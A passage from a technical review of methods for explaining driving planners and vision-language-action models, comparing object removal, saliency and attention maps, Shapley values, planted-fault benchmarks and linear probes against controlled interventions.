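| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 | 9 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 | 78 |

Most of this order looks sensible, but fire hydrants come second, ahead of trucks, traffic lights and pedestrians. Either the model relies spuriously on hydrants, or a good deal of these averages comes from something other than the removed object. The spread within each class is much wider than the differences between classes. A quarter of the cars moved the path by less than 6 centimetres, while one moved it by 7.8 metres.

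The typical effect on driving is small. In every class, the mean FD is between 2.6 and 2.9 times the mean AD. The ratio would be 2 if the gap between the paths widened at a constant rate, and 3 if it grew with the square of time, as it does after a constant change in acceleration. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) gives a horizon of 6.4 seconds for the closely related Alpamayo-R1. If the paths here cover the same time, the mean FD of 0.98 metres for cars corresponds to a constant change in acceleration of about 0.05 m/s², which a passenger would not notice.

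The traffic lights are the best evidence that the removals capture something meaningful. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. A network that obeys signals should show this difference, and the size of the edit is unlikely to explain it, because red and green lights take up similar areas of the image. The difference could still come from the scenes, since a model waiting at a junction may be less certain about when to move off. Comparing the lights with other objects from the same frames would test that.

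However, Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. The overall mean implies an average deviation of 0.40 to 0.56 metres for the other 412, depending on how the 119 split between red and green. Even the low end of that range is above the average for cars. Some of the 412 lights showed no visible signal, so at least part of their deviation is probably not a response to the signal.

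Object size is a confounder here, as it was for masks. The highest-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second covered 13,932, and those ranked below fifth covered fewer than 5,000. The matching control would be to repaint an equally large area of empty road.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

In one scene, the object with the largest deviation was a tennis racket, which Panda and colleagues list among the cases in which the model seems to respond to things a driver would ignore. Chance could also explain this result. Each frame has about 15 objects, so each object would rank first about once in 15 times if the order were random. The rarest classes, which include benches, handbags, stop signs and tennis rackets, contain 66 objects, so we would expect one of them to rank first in four or five scenes by chance. Objects from these classes ranked first in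 three scenes, twice a stop sign and once the racket.

The common classes take first place roughly in proportion to how often they appear. People make up 20% of the objects and 23% of the first places, and traffic lights make up 17% and 20%. Trucks are overrepresented, with 6% of the objects and 14% of the first places, and so are buses, but they also need the largest edits.

Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times with the same images and network weights, changing only the random seed used for sampling. Just 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three, and 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. An object's best and worst ranks differed by 4.7 places on average.

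If the rankings of 15 objects were completely random, a top-three object would have a 4% chance of staying in the top three in both other runs. About 0.4% of objects would keep their exact rank, and an object's best and worst ranks would differ by about 7.5 places on average. The actual rankings therefore contain real information. Still, an engineer who reported the three most influential objects from a single run would mostly name objects that drop out of the top three on a rerun.

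Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be true, but the unstable ranking does not establish it, because sampling noise could change the ranking even if one object determined the path. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how far the mean path moves between runs on the same unedited image. They report neither this variation nor the number of paths they averaged.

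Prasad and colleagues found that, in three simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1's paths for the same unedited input differed by an average of 3.23 metres between seeds. Averaging K independent paths divides this difference by √K, so 16 paths would reduce it to about 0.8 metres, and about 86 would be needed to reduce it to 0.35 metres, the average effect of removing a car. These figures come from a compressed version of the model and synthetic video, so they are only a rough guide to the noise in the nuScenes experiment.

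A better approach is to run the original and edited images with identical random numbers. When Prasad and colleagues did this, repeated runs on the same input gave exactly the same path, and they could measure an effect of 0.107 metres, one-thirtieth of the difference between seeds. Several seeds are still needed, because removing a car may affect the path for one random draw and not for another. Matching the random numbers also doesn't remove the network's response to meaningless edits, which becomes the relevant noise floor.

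Averaging over a class does not remove the noise either. AD is a distance, so random shifts in any direction increase it, and every class mean in the table includes some noise. For cars, whose deviations are typically small, noise could make up a large part of the mean.

Two other results are also less informative than they appear. In 148 of the 210 scenes, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the scene's mean, and the average was 2.43 standard deviations above. Panda and colleagues take this as disproportionate influence, but skewed noise alone could produce a similar average. The largest of 15 random draws from an exponential distribution, a simple model of such noise, is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the distribution's mean.

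They also found that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best sampled path closer to the human driver's recorded path, and suggest that the model takes in the scene as a whole. However, random changes would also improve about half of the paths.

### What remains in the edited image

Inpainting avoids the grey rectangles of the masking tests, but the edited image can still contain traces of the object. If the edit covers only a tight outline of a car, the car's shadow and the glow of its brake lights on wet asphalt stay in the image, and the network may keep braking even though the car is gone.

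*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* took more care than most studies to remove objects cleanly. Five people rated the output of three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which can extend an edit beyond the object's outline, scored 4.67 for removing shadows, reflections and glare, against 3.44 and 3.21 for the other two. The researchers also discarded scenes with visible leftovers, such as red glare from the tail light of a removed car.

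Large objects are the hardest to remove cleanly. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) notes that conventional inpainting tools often introduce artefacts when the mask is large. People checked every edited image in that study. Editing tools may also alter pixels elsewhere in the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows a map of the detected changes beside its edited images, which makes these side effects easier to spot.

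The nuScenes experiment had a more basic problem because its inputs put the network out of distribution before Panda and colleagues removed anything. They gave the model one still front image per scene and set the other five cameras to zero. This kept the removed object from showing up in another view or frame. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* found that blanking the camera inputs moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 3.24 metres on average, even with paired seeds. The black cameras were the same in both images of a pair, so they cannot by themselves produce a deviation, but they can change how strongly the network reacts to a removal. For example, a bus at the edge of the front view may matter more when the side camera that would also have shown it is black.

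Zeroed inputs are less of a problem if they also appeared in training. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, randomly masked some of their planner's inputs during training, then set each input to zero in simulated driving tests. Zeroing the top-down scene features built from cameras and lidar hurt performance badly, whereas zeroing the list of obstacles made no significant difference. They conclude that the list is unimportant, but it is at least as likely that the list is redundant, since the scene features also show the obstacles.

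### From the image to the trajectory module

To trace the effect of a removal through the network, Panda and colleagues compared activations from the original and edited images. They focused mainly on the last token of the language model's sequence, which they treat as the point where information passes to the trajectory expert, the module that generates the path. They measured change there as one minus the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors, which is zero if both point in the same direction. The median change was 0.0002, an angle of about one degree.

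They then compared this internal change with the change in trajectory error, measured as the distance between the human driver's path and the closest path the model had sampled. Dividing both quantities at their medians gave four groups:

| | Small change in trajectory error | Large change in trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Large change at the handoff | Decoupled, 16.9% | Coupled, 33.0% |
| Small change at the handoff | Transparent, 33.1% | Silent, 16.9% |

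If the two quantities were unrelated, median splits would put 25% of the removals in each group. A median split also forces the decoupled and silent groups to be the same size, and likewise the coupled and transparent groups, apart from rounding. The four percentages therefore contain only one independent result, which the phi coefficient, a correlation for two-way splits, expresses as

φ = (0.330 × 0.331 − 0.169 × 0.169) / 0.25 ≈ 0.32.

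This is a weak association. The handoff correctly indicates whether the error changed a lot or a little in 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Splitting at the median also discards information. If both quantities were jointly normal, a phi of 0.32 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48.

Trajectory error was a poor choice for this comparison because, as with Kim and Canny's masking filter, the output can move from one side of the human driver's choice to the other without changing the error. Panda and colleagues also use a best-of-several measure here, though they reject such measures for ranking objects because one lucky sample can make an object look influential. Some removals in the decoupled and transparent groups may have moved the path considerably. Grouping the removals by AD would have avoided the problem.

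The silent group matters most to anyone who reads internal signals. In this group, the last token barely changed but the trajectory error changed, and AD reached 1.18 metres. A monitor based only on this token would miss about a third of the removals with an above-median change in error, and a third of its alarms would be for removals with a below-median change.

Panda and colleagues suggest that the influence bypasses the last token, and the model's design makes this likely. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) says that each block of the trajectory expert (also called the action decoder) draws on the language model's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of the tokens the model has processed. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) says that each layer of the expert attends to the full cache of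 the corresponding language-model layer. The expert can therefore take information about a missing car directly from the image tokens, and the last token is only one of about 3,000.

Kim and colleagues also found evidence that the module uses this access. In Alpamayo 1.5, they used gradients to estimate how much each attention head and channel of the language model mattered for writing the reasoning and for generating the path. In the late layers, importance for the reasoning was concentrated on text tokens, while importance for the path was still spread across image, text and vehicle-history tokens. Keeping only the heads and channels that mattered for the reasoning preserved the text but made the path worse, and keeping only those that mattered for the path damaged the text.

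Experiments that change the attention weights directly support the same conclusion. Prasad and colleagues increased the attention to one vehicle's image tokens only during the passes that generate the path. In 50 simulated lane-change scenes, applying the strongest setting to the last eight layers moved the path by about 17 centimetres on average, and the written reasoning stayed the same. In a five-scene comparison, applying it to the first eight layers moved the path by 2 centimetres, and applying it to all 36 layers moved it by 68 centimetres.

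This shows that image tokens can affect the path without any change in the text. Prasad and colleagues did not boost an equal number of background tokens for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to that vehicle. The path also tended to shift towards the vehicle, so stronger attention to a hazard does not necessarily make the car keep farther away from it.

Panda and colleagues also report that the trajectory expert amplifies differences at the handoff by a factor of 115 to 180 on average, and by more than 1,000 in some silent cases. Silent cases combine a tiny change at the handoff with a large change in the result, so the ratio of the two is bound to be extreme. Because the expert has access to the full cache, the information may also have arrived through other tokens, in which case the expert did not amplify the handoff.

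### Signs of a measurement error

Some of the internal measurements are hard to trust. Panda and colleagues measure change as one minus cosine similarity, which cannot be negative, yet they report values of about −10⁻⁷ at the removed object's position in the vision encoder. They interpret the minus sign as evidence that the edited region is more consistent than the original, but rounding in single-precision arithmetic produces such values when two vectors are practically identical.

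Replacing a bus with asphalt should change the features at the bus's position. If they don't change, a likely explanation is that the code read the wrong positions or compared the wrong activations. Prasad and colleagues checked every token position against the model's record of the image tokens, because a small change in how the software resizes images can shift the mapping between image positions and tokens without causing an error. The last token has a fixed position, so a mapping error would not affect the four groups.

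The logit lens converts intermediate activations into probabilities for words. When Panda and colleagues used it, removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and they conclude that the model does not represent object identity at the level of words in any layer. Yet Alpamayo's written reasoning names objects. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling*, the regenerated reasoning of three models, two of them versions of Alpamayo, never cited the removed object as still present. Object identity must therefore reach the words somewhere, and the logit lens may have missed it.

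However, the written reasoning cannot replace an internal signal, because the path does not always follow it. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 at first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the removal, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but the path stayed roughly the same. Even on unedited scenes, the path ended on the side named in the text in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA generates its path as a continuation of the text, and its path ended on the named side in 187 of 202 cases on a different dataset.

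### Shapley and gradient maps

Removing one object at a time from camera images fails to show which objects matter when the cues are redundant, as it did with the two cars at the T-junction. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crosswalk and two red lights, each of which means that the car should stop.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way around this. They average an object's contribution over all the orders in which the objects could appear:

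φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of objects, S is a set of objects without object i, and v(S) is the result when only the objects in S are visible. In the crosswalk scene, v is 1 if the car stops and 0 if it drives on. Each cue makes a difference only when it is added first, which happens in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of 1/3. The scores show that all three cues count, but not that the car would still stop if any one of them were removed, so an engineer would also need the results of removing each cue on its own.

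Shapley values also require a lot of computation, since a scene with 15 objects has 32,768 possible subsets. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) reduces the computation by sampling subsets. PixelSHAP masks the hidden objects and measures how similar the model's written answer is to its original one. For the test, GPT-4o generated questions about a set of everyday photos and identified the object each answer should depend on. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 50 to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for choosing the most central object and 23% for choosing the largest.

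Goldshmidt reports a gain over the central object of 23 to 30 percentage points across models. That range is correct for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the gain was only 12 and 15 points for the two open models. Also, the target object is the one that should determine the answer, and the model may have used a different one.

In the comparison of masks, a larger effect did not mean a better identification, which is relevant to the size problem in the Alpamayo study. Covering an object's whole bounding box changed the answers most in all four models, but it identified the target less often than a box that left neighbouring objects visible, probably because the whole box also hid some of those neighbours.

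A follow-up, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), applies PixelSHAP to 250 road scenes and reports better results than a version of RISE that masks random sets of objects. Three annotators picked a random object in each scene and wrote a driving question that required attention to it. The method still explains a model's written answers rather than its planned path. Removing a parked van from the image could move that path by half a metre without changing the model's advice about a pedestrian.

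*TuringPAI* (2026) computes integrated-gradients maps across seven cameras for the planned path of a driving vision-language-action model, and notes that researchers have seldom used such maps to evaluate these models. In one example, the map for one version of the model highlights a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left more clearly than the map for another version. The paper suggests that this road user may be an additional cue for the path, but it compares the maps only visually. Removing the road user from the images and rerunning both versions would test the suggestion.

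Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, tested their maps by intervention, although on a model that controls robot arms. Like Alpamayo, the model generates its actions over several denoising steps while attending to image and text tokens. Their method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so that a weight counts only if increasing it would raise the output score. They masked the highest-scoring image regions and compared the effect with masking random regions of the same size. Masking the highest-scoring regions had a clearly larger effect on both sets of tasks. Their method did not consistently beat plain attention weights. On one set of tasks, it did better only when more than half of the image patches remained visible.

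Yang and colleagues compute saliency maps by intervening on the image. For three camera-based planners, they score a set of image regions by how well it preserves the path when everything else is masked, and by how much the path changes when only that set is masked. At the crosswalk, each cue alone would pass the first test and fail the second because the cues are redundant. The spread of the resulting maps also helped predict collisions, with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Models based only on the number and arrangement of objects scored between 0.55 and 0.64. A map can therefore be useful as a warning even if nobody has compared it with realistic removals.

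For Alpamayo 1, much of the material for such a comparison already exists. Panda and colleagues extracted the attention from the handoff token to each object's image patches, but did not report how it relates to the deviations. The trajectory expert's own attention to those patches would be more relevant, since the expert reads the whole cache. A researcher could rank the objects in each scene by that attention, by pooled gradients, and by the average deviation after removal over many paired seeds. Comparing the removal rankings from two halves of the seeds would first show how consistent they are, which limits how well any map could be expected to match them.

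## Scenes where the right answer is known: moving, inserting and masking objects

A saliency map of an ordinary street scene is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which objects the network should respond to. An experimenter who controls the scene can turn a claim based on the map into a prediction. Suppose a map highlights the traffic cones around roadworks, and an engineer concludes that the network has learned to steer around blocked lanes. If that is right, the planned path should stay in its lane when the engineer moves the cones to the other side of the road. If the path still swerves, the conclusion is wrong, even though the cones do influence the plan.

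### Claims about Atari games

This approach has a forerunner in research on video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). They found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental support. One was supported by more runs of the game, and the other two by changes to the game itself, such as placing an extra pellet beside a route that a Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves, which supported the claim that it had memorised them.

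Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention. A distortion, such as a grey box masking a car, changes the pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under test intact. For example, moving both the ego vehicle and the car in front of it 50 metres down a straight road preserves the gap between them. A fat-hand intervention also alters the concept, or something else that matters. Removing a lorry from a camera image is fat-handed if it reveals a pedestrian behind the lorry.

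Whether an intervention preserves or changes a concept depends on which concept the claim is about. For example, moving roadworks to the opposite lane preserves the concept "there are roadworks" but changes "my lane is blocked".

Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments on versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit, and computed saliency from gradients, from blurring and from masking whole objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted all the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts in one direction and grew for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

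This counts against the general claim about tunnels, but the map may still be accurate, because an agent that exploits tunnels on only one side of the screen would produce a map like this.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was salient for most of the game. Atrey and colleagues froze it, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered the reward the agent earned, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as before. For object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so saliency accounted for at most 7.5% of the variance in reward.

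The paper describes all but one of these four correlations as insignificant, while its appendix gives significant p-values for three. Neither account is very reliable, because the p-values treat about 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent observations. Early deaths may also have distorted the correlations, because the researchers set a dead agent's saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward.

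The map marked the score as important, and changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the two methods agree on the simplest question, whether the score matters. But the strength of the saliency could not predict how much each change would harm the agent, which people often want to learn from a map too.

Another hypothesis was that nearby enemies are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. With object masking, moving the enemies barely changed their saliency, and the correlations with distance lay between −0.063 and 0.039. With the blurring method, nearer enemies tended to be more salient during normal play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, although the paper reports no correlation for this method. Most of that relationship disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Something else in normal play, such as where enemies tend to be at certain moments,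 may have produced it.

They did not report whether moving an enemy changed the agent's next move, so the constant saliency could be a fault in the map or a correct sign that the agent ignores distance. A complete test has to record both the map and the agent's behaviour before and after each change.

### Moving roadworks and turning the car

Gerstenecker and colleagues made similar changes to the object list of PlanT 2.0 and recorded the plan. They moved a roadworks site from the ego vehicle's lane to the opposite lane, then to the edge of the road. In both positions, the planned path still swerved as if the site blocked the ego vehicle's lane. The cones seem to trigger the same manoeuvre wherever they are. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety among obstacles in the CARLA simulator.

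Deleting the cones from the original scene would not have exposed this fault, because the path would have straightened, as it should when a blocked lane clears. Deletion shows that the cones affect the path, but the engineer has to move them to find out whether their position does too.

They also turned the ego vehicle while it was waiting behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic to pass. In all four scenarios tested, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. The training data probably caused this. The rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 imitates pulls out only when the road is free, and the data contain only successful drives, so a car at that angle nearly always had a clear road. A map that scores objects has no natural way to show this dependence, because the network receives positions relative to the ego vehicle, and turning the vehicle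 changes every object's coordinates at once.

In another test, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 planned lower speeds as Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the ego vehicle closer, but at less than 6 metres it planned to drive straight into the other car at 36 km/h. The training data contained no such late cut-ins, so the scene was out of distribution. That would make a masking result hard to interpret, but this result still counts as a failure because the scene is an ordinary traffic situation that the network's own driving can produce. CARLA releases the parked car according to the ego vehicle's speed, so braking too early delays the cut-in.

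These tests are case studies and give no estimate of how often the faults occur. They also include no saliency comparison. The attention study of PlanT 2.0 deleted objects but did not move or turn anything.

### Removing road users that people consider irrelevant

Researchers can't rerun recorded traffic to find out which road users mattered, but they can ask people. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) had five people label each scene in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A road user counted as causal if at least one of the five thought it would influence a human driver. On average, 13% of road users counted as causal. Deleting the other 87% should therefore not change a good forecast of the self-driving car's path.

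Roelofs and colleagues measured forecast error as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. Deleting all non-causal road users changed this error by 25 to 38%, depending on the model.

| Road users deleted | Mean absolute change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 |
| All non-causal | 0.131 |
| As many non-causal as there are causal | 0.051 |
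| All stationary | 0.089 |

The first two rows are close largely because there are many more non-causal road users than causal ones. Deleting causal road users changes the error almost three times as much as deleting the same number of non-causal ones, so the models distinguish between the two groups.

Like Kim and Canny's masking filter, this measure can miss a change in the path. Deleting the causal road users reduced the error in 43% of scenes. Once they are gone, the recorded path may no longer be the right answer, because the human driver was reacting to them. Roelofs and colleagues also compared the overlap between the old and new sets of predicted paths, which avoids this problem. The forecasts again changed least when the researchers deleted the smaller number of non-causal road users.

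After the deletions, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models partly infer where the road runs from the other vehicles, although they also receive a detailed map. The emptied scenes may also have been unfamiliar to the models. Training with some non-causal road users missing reduced the relative change only from 38.0 to 37.0%, which seems to count against this explanation. But the training dropped road users with a probability of only 10%, so it hardly prepared the model for scenes with 87% of them removed.

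The labels are also imperfect. Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue of five, even though braking by the front car would eventually affect the ego vehicle. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticise this omission and the deletion of road users in groups. They simulated crowds of pedestrians and reran each scene without one of the neighbours to find the true effect of each removal. When they removed more than two individually irrelevant neighbours together, the simulated pedestrian often changed course. This is another case of redundancy, so a forecast that changes after a mass deletion may be correct.

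Rahimi and colleagues then compared the true effects with those predicted by six forecasting models. The average error was 0.024 to 0.049 for irrelevant neighbours and 0.330 to 0.724 for influential ones. They conclude that the models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours and that underestimating the influential ones is the bigger problem. However, the small errors for irrelevant neighbours are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because a model that never reacted to anyone would have no error for neighbours with no effect. Neither study compared its removals with saliency maps.

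### A planner with planted faults

In a synthetic benchmark, researchers can build the fault into the planner themselves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, a study by researchers at the carmaker Geely, did this to test a method for finding spurious reliance. The method combines the removal effect with a physical estimate of whether an object could matter at all. The estimate is

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω,

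where c is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the object's expected path overlaps the ego vehicle's, and ω is a weight for the type of object. The urgency τ rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision shrinks. CADET divides each removal effect by the largest one in the frame to get a relative influence I between 0 and 1, and scores the object as

I × (1 − ρ).

It flags objects that score above 0.5, unless their ρ is 0.6 or more. Another factor, which accounts for influence that varies with weather or location, had no effect in the main experiments.

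The benchmark has 400 simple scenes and a rule-based mock planner that brakes for real hazards. Guo and colleagues also programmed the planner to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. The average mailbox had a relative influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.79. Vehicles in or entering the ego vehicle's path had almost as much influence, 0.76, but their average ρ of 0.78 lowered their scores.

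CADET found the planted faults with an F1 of 0.92. The next-best method, which flags every object with a large removal effect, reached 0.50. It found 92% of the faults, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were faults, because it also flagged vehicles that the planner was right to brake for. The removal effect correctly measured the planner's dependence on both kinds of object, but separating justified from spurious dependence required outside information.

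CADET has an advantage on this benchmark partly because ρ is calculated from path overlap and time to collision, and the mock planner's real hazards are mostly objects in its path with a short time to collision. On real roads, an ambulance parked on the verge may get a low ρ, although a careful driver would slow down for it.

### Influence in a real planner

Guo and colleagues also applied CADET to SparseDrive, a trained planner that turns six camera images into internal descriptions of nearby road users. In 81 frames from nuScenes, they set one description at a time to zero and reran only the planning part. This is easier than editing the images but removes the road user less completely, because the descriptions of neighbouring road users may retain traces of it.

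SparseDrive depends mainly on road users that could physically matter. They changed its plan by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.005 for those that could not, a ratio of about 9.5. In a separate analysis, however, the 150 road users that CADET flagged had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 causal ones. Guo and colleagues call this "a direct internal signature of causal confusion".

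The difference largely reflects how the groups were chosen. A road user is flagged only if it has more than half the influence of the most influential one in its frame, whereas the causal group includes every physically plausible road user, however little it affects the plan. Suppose ten irrelevant cars have effects of 0 except for one at 0.06, and two relevant cars have effects of 0.02 and 0.06. The relevant cars average 0.04 and the irrelevant ones 0.006, but the only irrelevant car that is flagged has an effect of 0.06. A fair comparison would apply the same influence threshold to both groups.

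Dividing by the largest effect in each frame can also make CADET flag road users that barely affect the plan. With 64 causal road users in 81 frames, at least 17 frames contain none. In each of those frames, the most influential road user still gets a relative influence of 1, even if removing it barely moves the plan. CADET then flags it if its ρ is below 0.5. A noise floor in absolute units would prevent this.

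### A test passed by construction, and insertion as a repair

Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether masking the flagged objects made a planner more stable. One test is to delete all the objects with a ρ near zero and measure how much the plan changes. A rule that masks every object with a low ρ gets a perfect score on this test whether or not the planner ever depended on those objects, because the rule has already removed them. This is an extreme version of the advantage that object occlusion had on deletion curves.

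They therefore added an insertion test, which places a new, harmless object well to the side of the ego vehicle's path, runs the full flagging and masking procedure with and without it, and compares the plans. The stability score is one minus the average normalised difference between the plans. The object is absent from the original scene, so CADET's choice of what to mask there cannot already have removed it.

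| Masking rule | Stability, deletion test | Stability, insertion test | Objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Everything with a low ρ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 67% |
| CADET | 0.98 | 0.97 | 13% |

With insertion, the crude rule is no longer guaranteed a perfect score, but the test still favours it. The new object is off the path, so it gets a low ρ and the rule masks it immediately. Guo and colleagues therefore say that the stability score has to be read together with the share of objects masked and the accuracy of the flags. CADET does far better on those two measures, because most of the objects the crude rule masks never influenced the planner.

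For SparseDrive they used only the deletion test, which favours masking, and CADET raised stability only slightly, from 0.887 to 0.896. They say they used no other test because real frames have no labels for irrelevant objects, but an inserted object needs no label, since the experimenter decides where to put it. Copying the internal description of a parked car from another frame might work, if the result resembles what SparseDrive normally produces.

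Inserting objects would also be a good way to test saliency maps. A map that highlights a harmless new object when the plan stays the same has produced a false positive, and a map that doesn't highlight the object when the plan changes has missed a dependence. Guo and colleagues did not compare CADET with gradients or attention weights. They note that SparseDrive uses a fast attention routine that does not return attention weights, although a standard routine could compute them. Gradients would be easy to test first on their mock planner. If it treats a mailbox only as present or absent, a gradient with respect to the mailbox's position will miss the planted fault.

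### Attention and removal with scripted hazards

Two driving benchmarks with known hazards include an attention comparison. *RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,916 scenarios created in CARLA. In scenarios with an interacting road user, one person drove the ego vehicle while another acted out the hazard from a script. The researchers then inserted other road users whose paths never interfered with the ego vehicle's. Because they knew which object was the hazard, they could grade any method for identifying it.

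Kung and colleagues tested both a network that picks the object with the highest attention weight and the removal method of Li, Chan and Chen. Pao, Lu and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (2024) and added real nuScenes scenes with hand-labelled hazards. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

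| Method | RiskBench, Kung and colleagues | RiskBench, Pao and colleagues | nuScenes, Pao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 16.6 | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| Removal effect | 33.4 | 41.0 | 50.7 |

Removal scores higher than attention each time. Pao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1, which probably explains part of the rise on RiskBench. In the original test, attention barely beat picking objects at random, which scored 15.1. Flagging everything within 10 metres scored 53.6, well above both methods.

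The comparison has two serious limitations. The attention and removal results came from different networks, so a weaker network could explain some of the gap. As with human labels, the benchmark also scores a method on whether it identifies the dangerous object rather than the one the network uses, so removal can score lower for accurately describing a faulty network.

In some scenes, removal was no better than attention at avoiding false alarms about harmless road users. Both methods had a false-alarm rate of 4.7% when there was no hazard. Among about 28,300 harmless cases involving the opposite lane, Pao and colleagues counted 1,951 false alarms for removal and 1,861 for attention. They attribute such errors to the networks' poor modelling of which movements a road allows. Their own version of removal takes objects out of a top-down representation of the road that includes lane lines and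 the car's likely destination. It needs no inpainting and reduced the false alarms in the opposite lane to 694.

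## Linear probes compared with removals and activation edits

A linear probe is trained on a network's activations without using its output, so a high score shows only that a layer contains the information, as with the toy planner's unused unit. To find out whether the network uses that information, an engineer has to remove an object from the scene, or edit the activations that describe it, and see whether the output changes.

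Much of what enters a network stays readable for several layers whether or not anything depends on it, so unused information is probably common. A high probe score alone doesn't show that a network uses a piece of information, or even that it has learned to represent it.

### Controls on the probe

The simplest control is a second probe trained on the raw input. If the input lists each car's position and speed, a linear model can make a fair guess at where the car will be one second later, and only the improvement over that guess reflects the network's processing. Random layers can also make a quantity easier to read, as in Alain and Bengio's untrained network, so the improvement may not come from training. A probe on an untrained copy of the driving network would therefore be a stricter baseline.

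A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a language network, with probes that predict each word's part of speech. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag that stays the same at each occurrence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

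Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this control, that a network cannot encode random labels. The paper's own probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By selectivity, the gap between the two, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption about random labels. Each random label in the control task depends on the word's identity, which a language network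 does encode, so success on that task partly reflects the network.

In driving, a probe's control has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem in language models, because its label depended partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. A probe that predicts where a car will be could similarly rely on where the car is now. An engineer could shuffle the future positions among cars that are now in the same position and retrain the probe. The drop in accuracy would show how much the original probe reads about the motion of individual cars. None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability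 research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes a property, but even a perfectly selective probe may be reading activations that never affect the output.

### Erasing what the probe found

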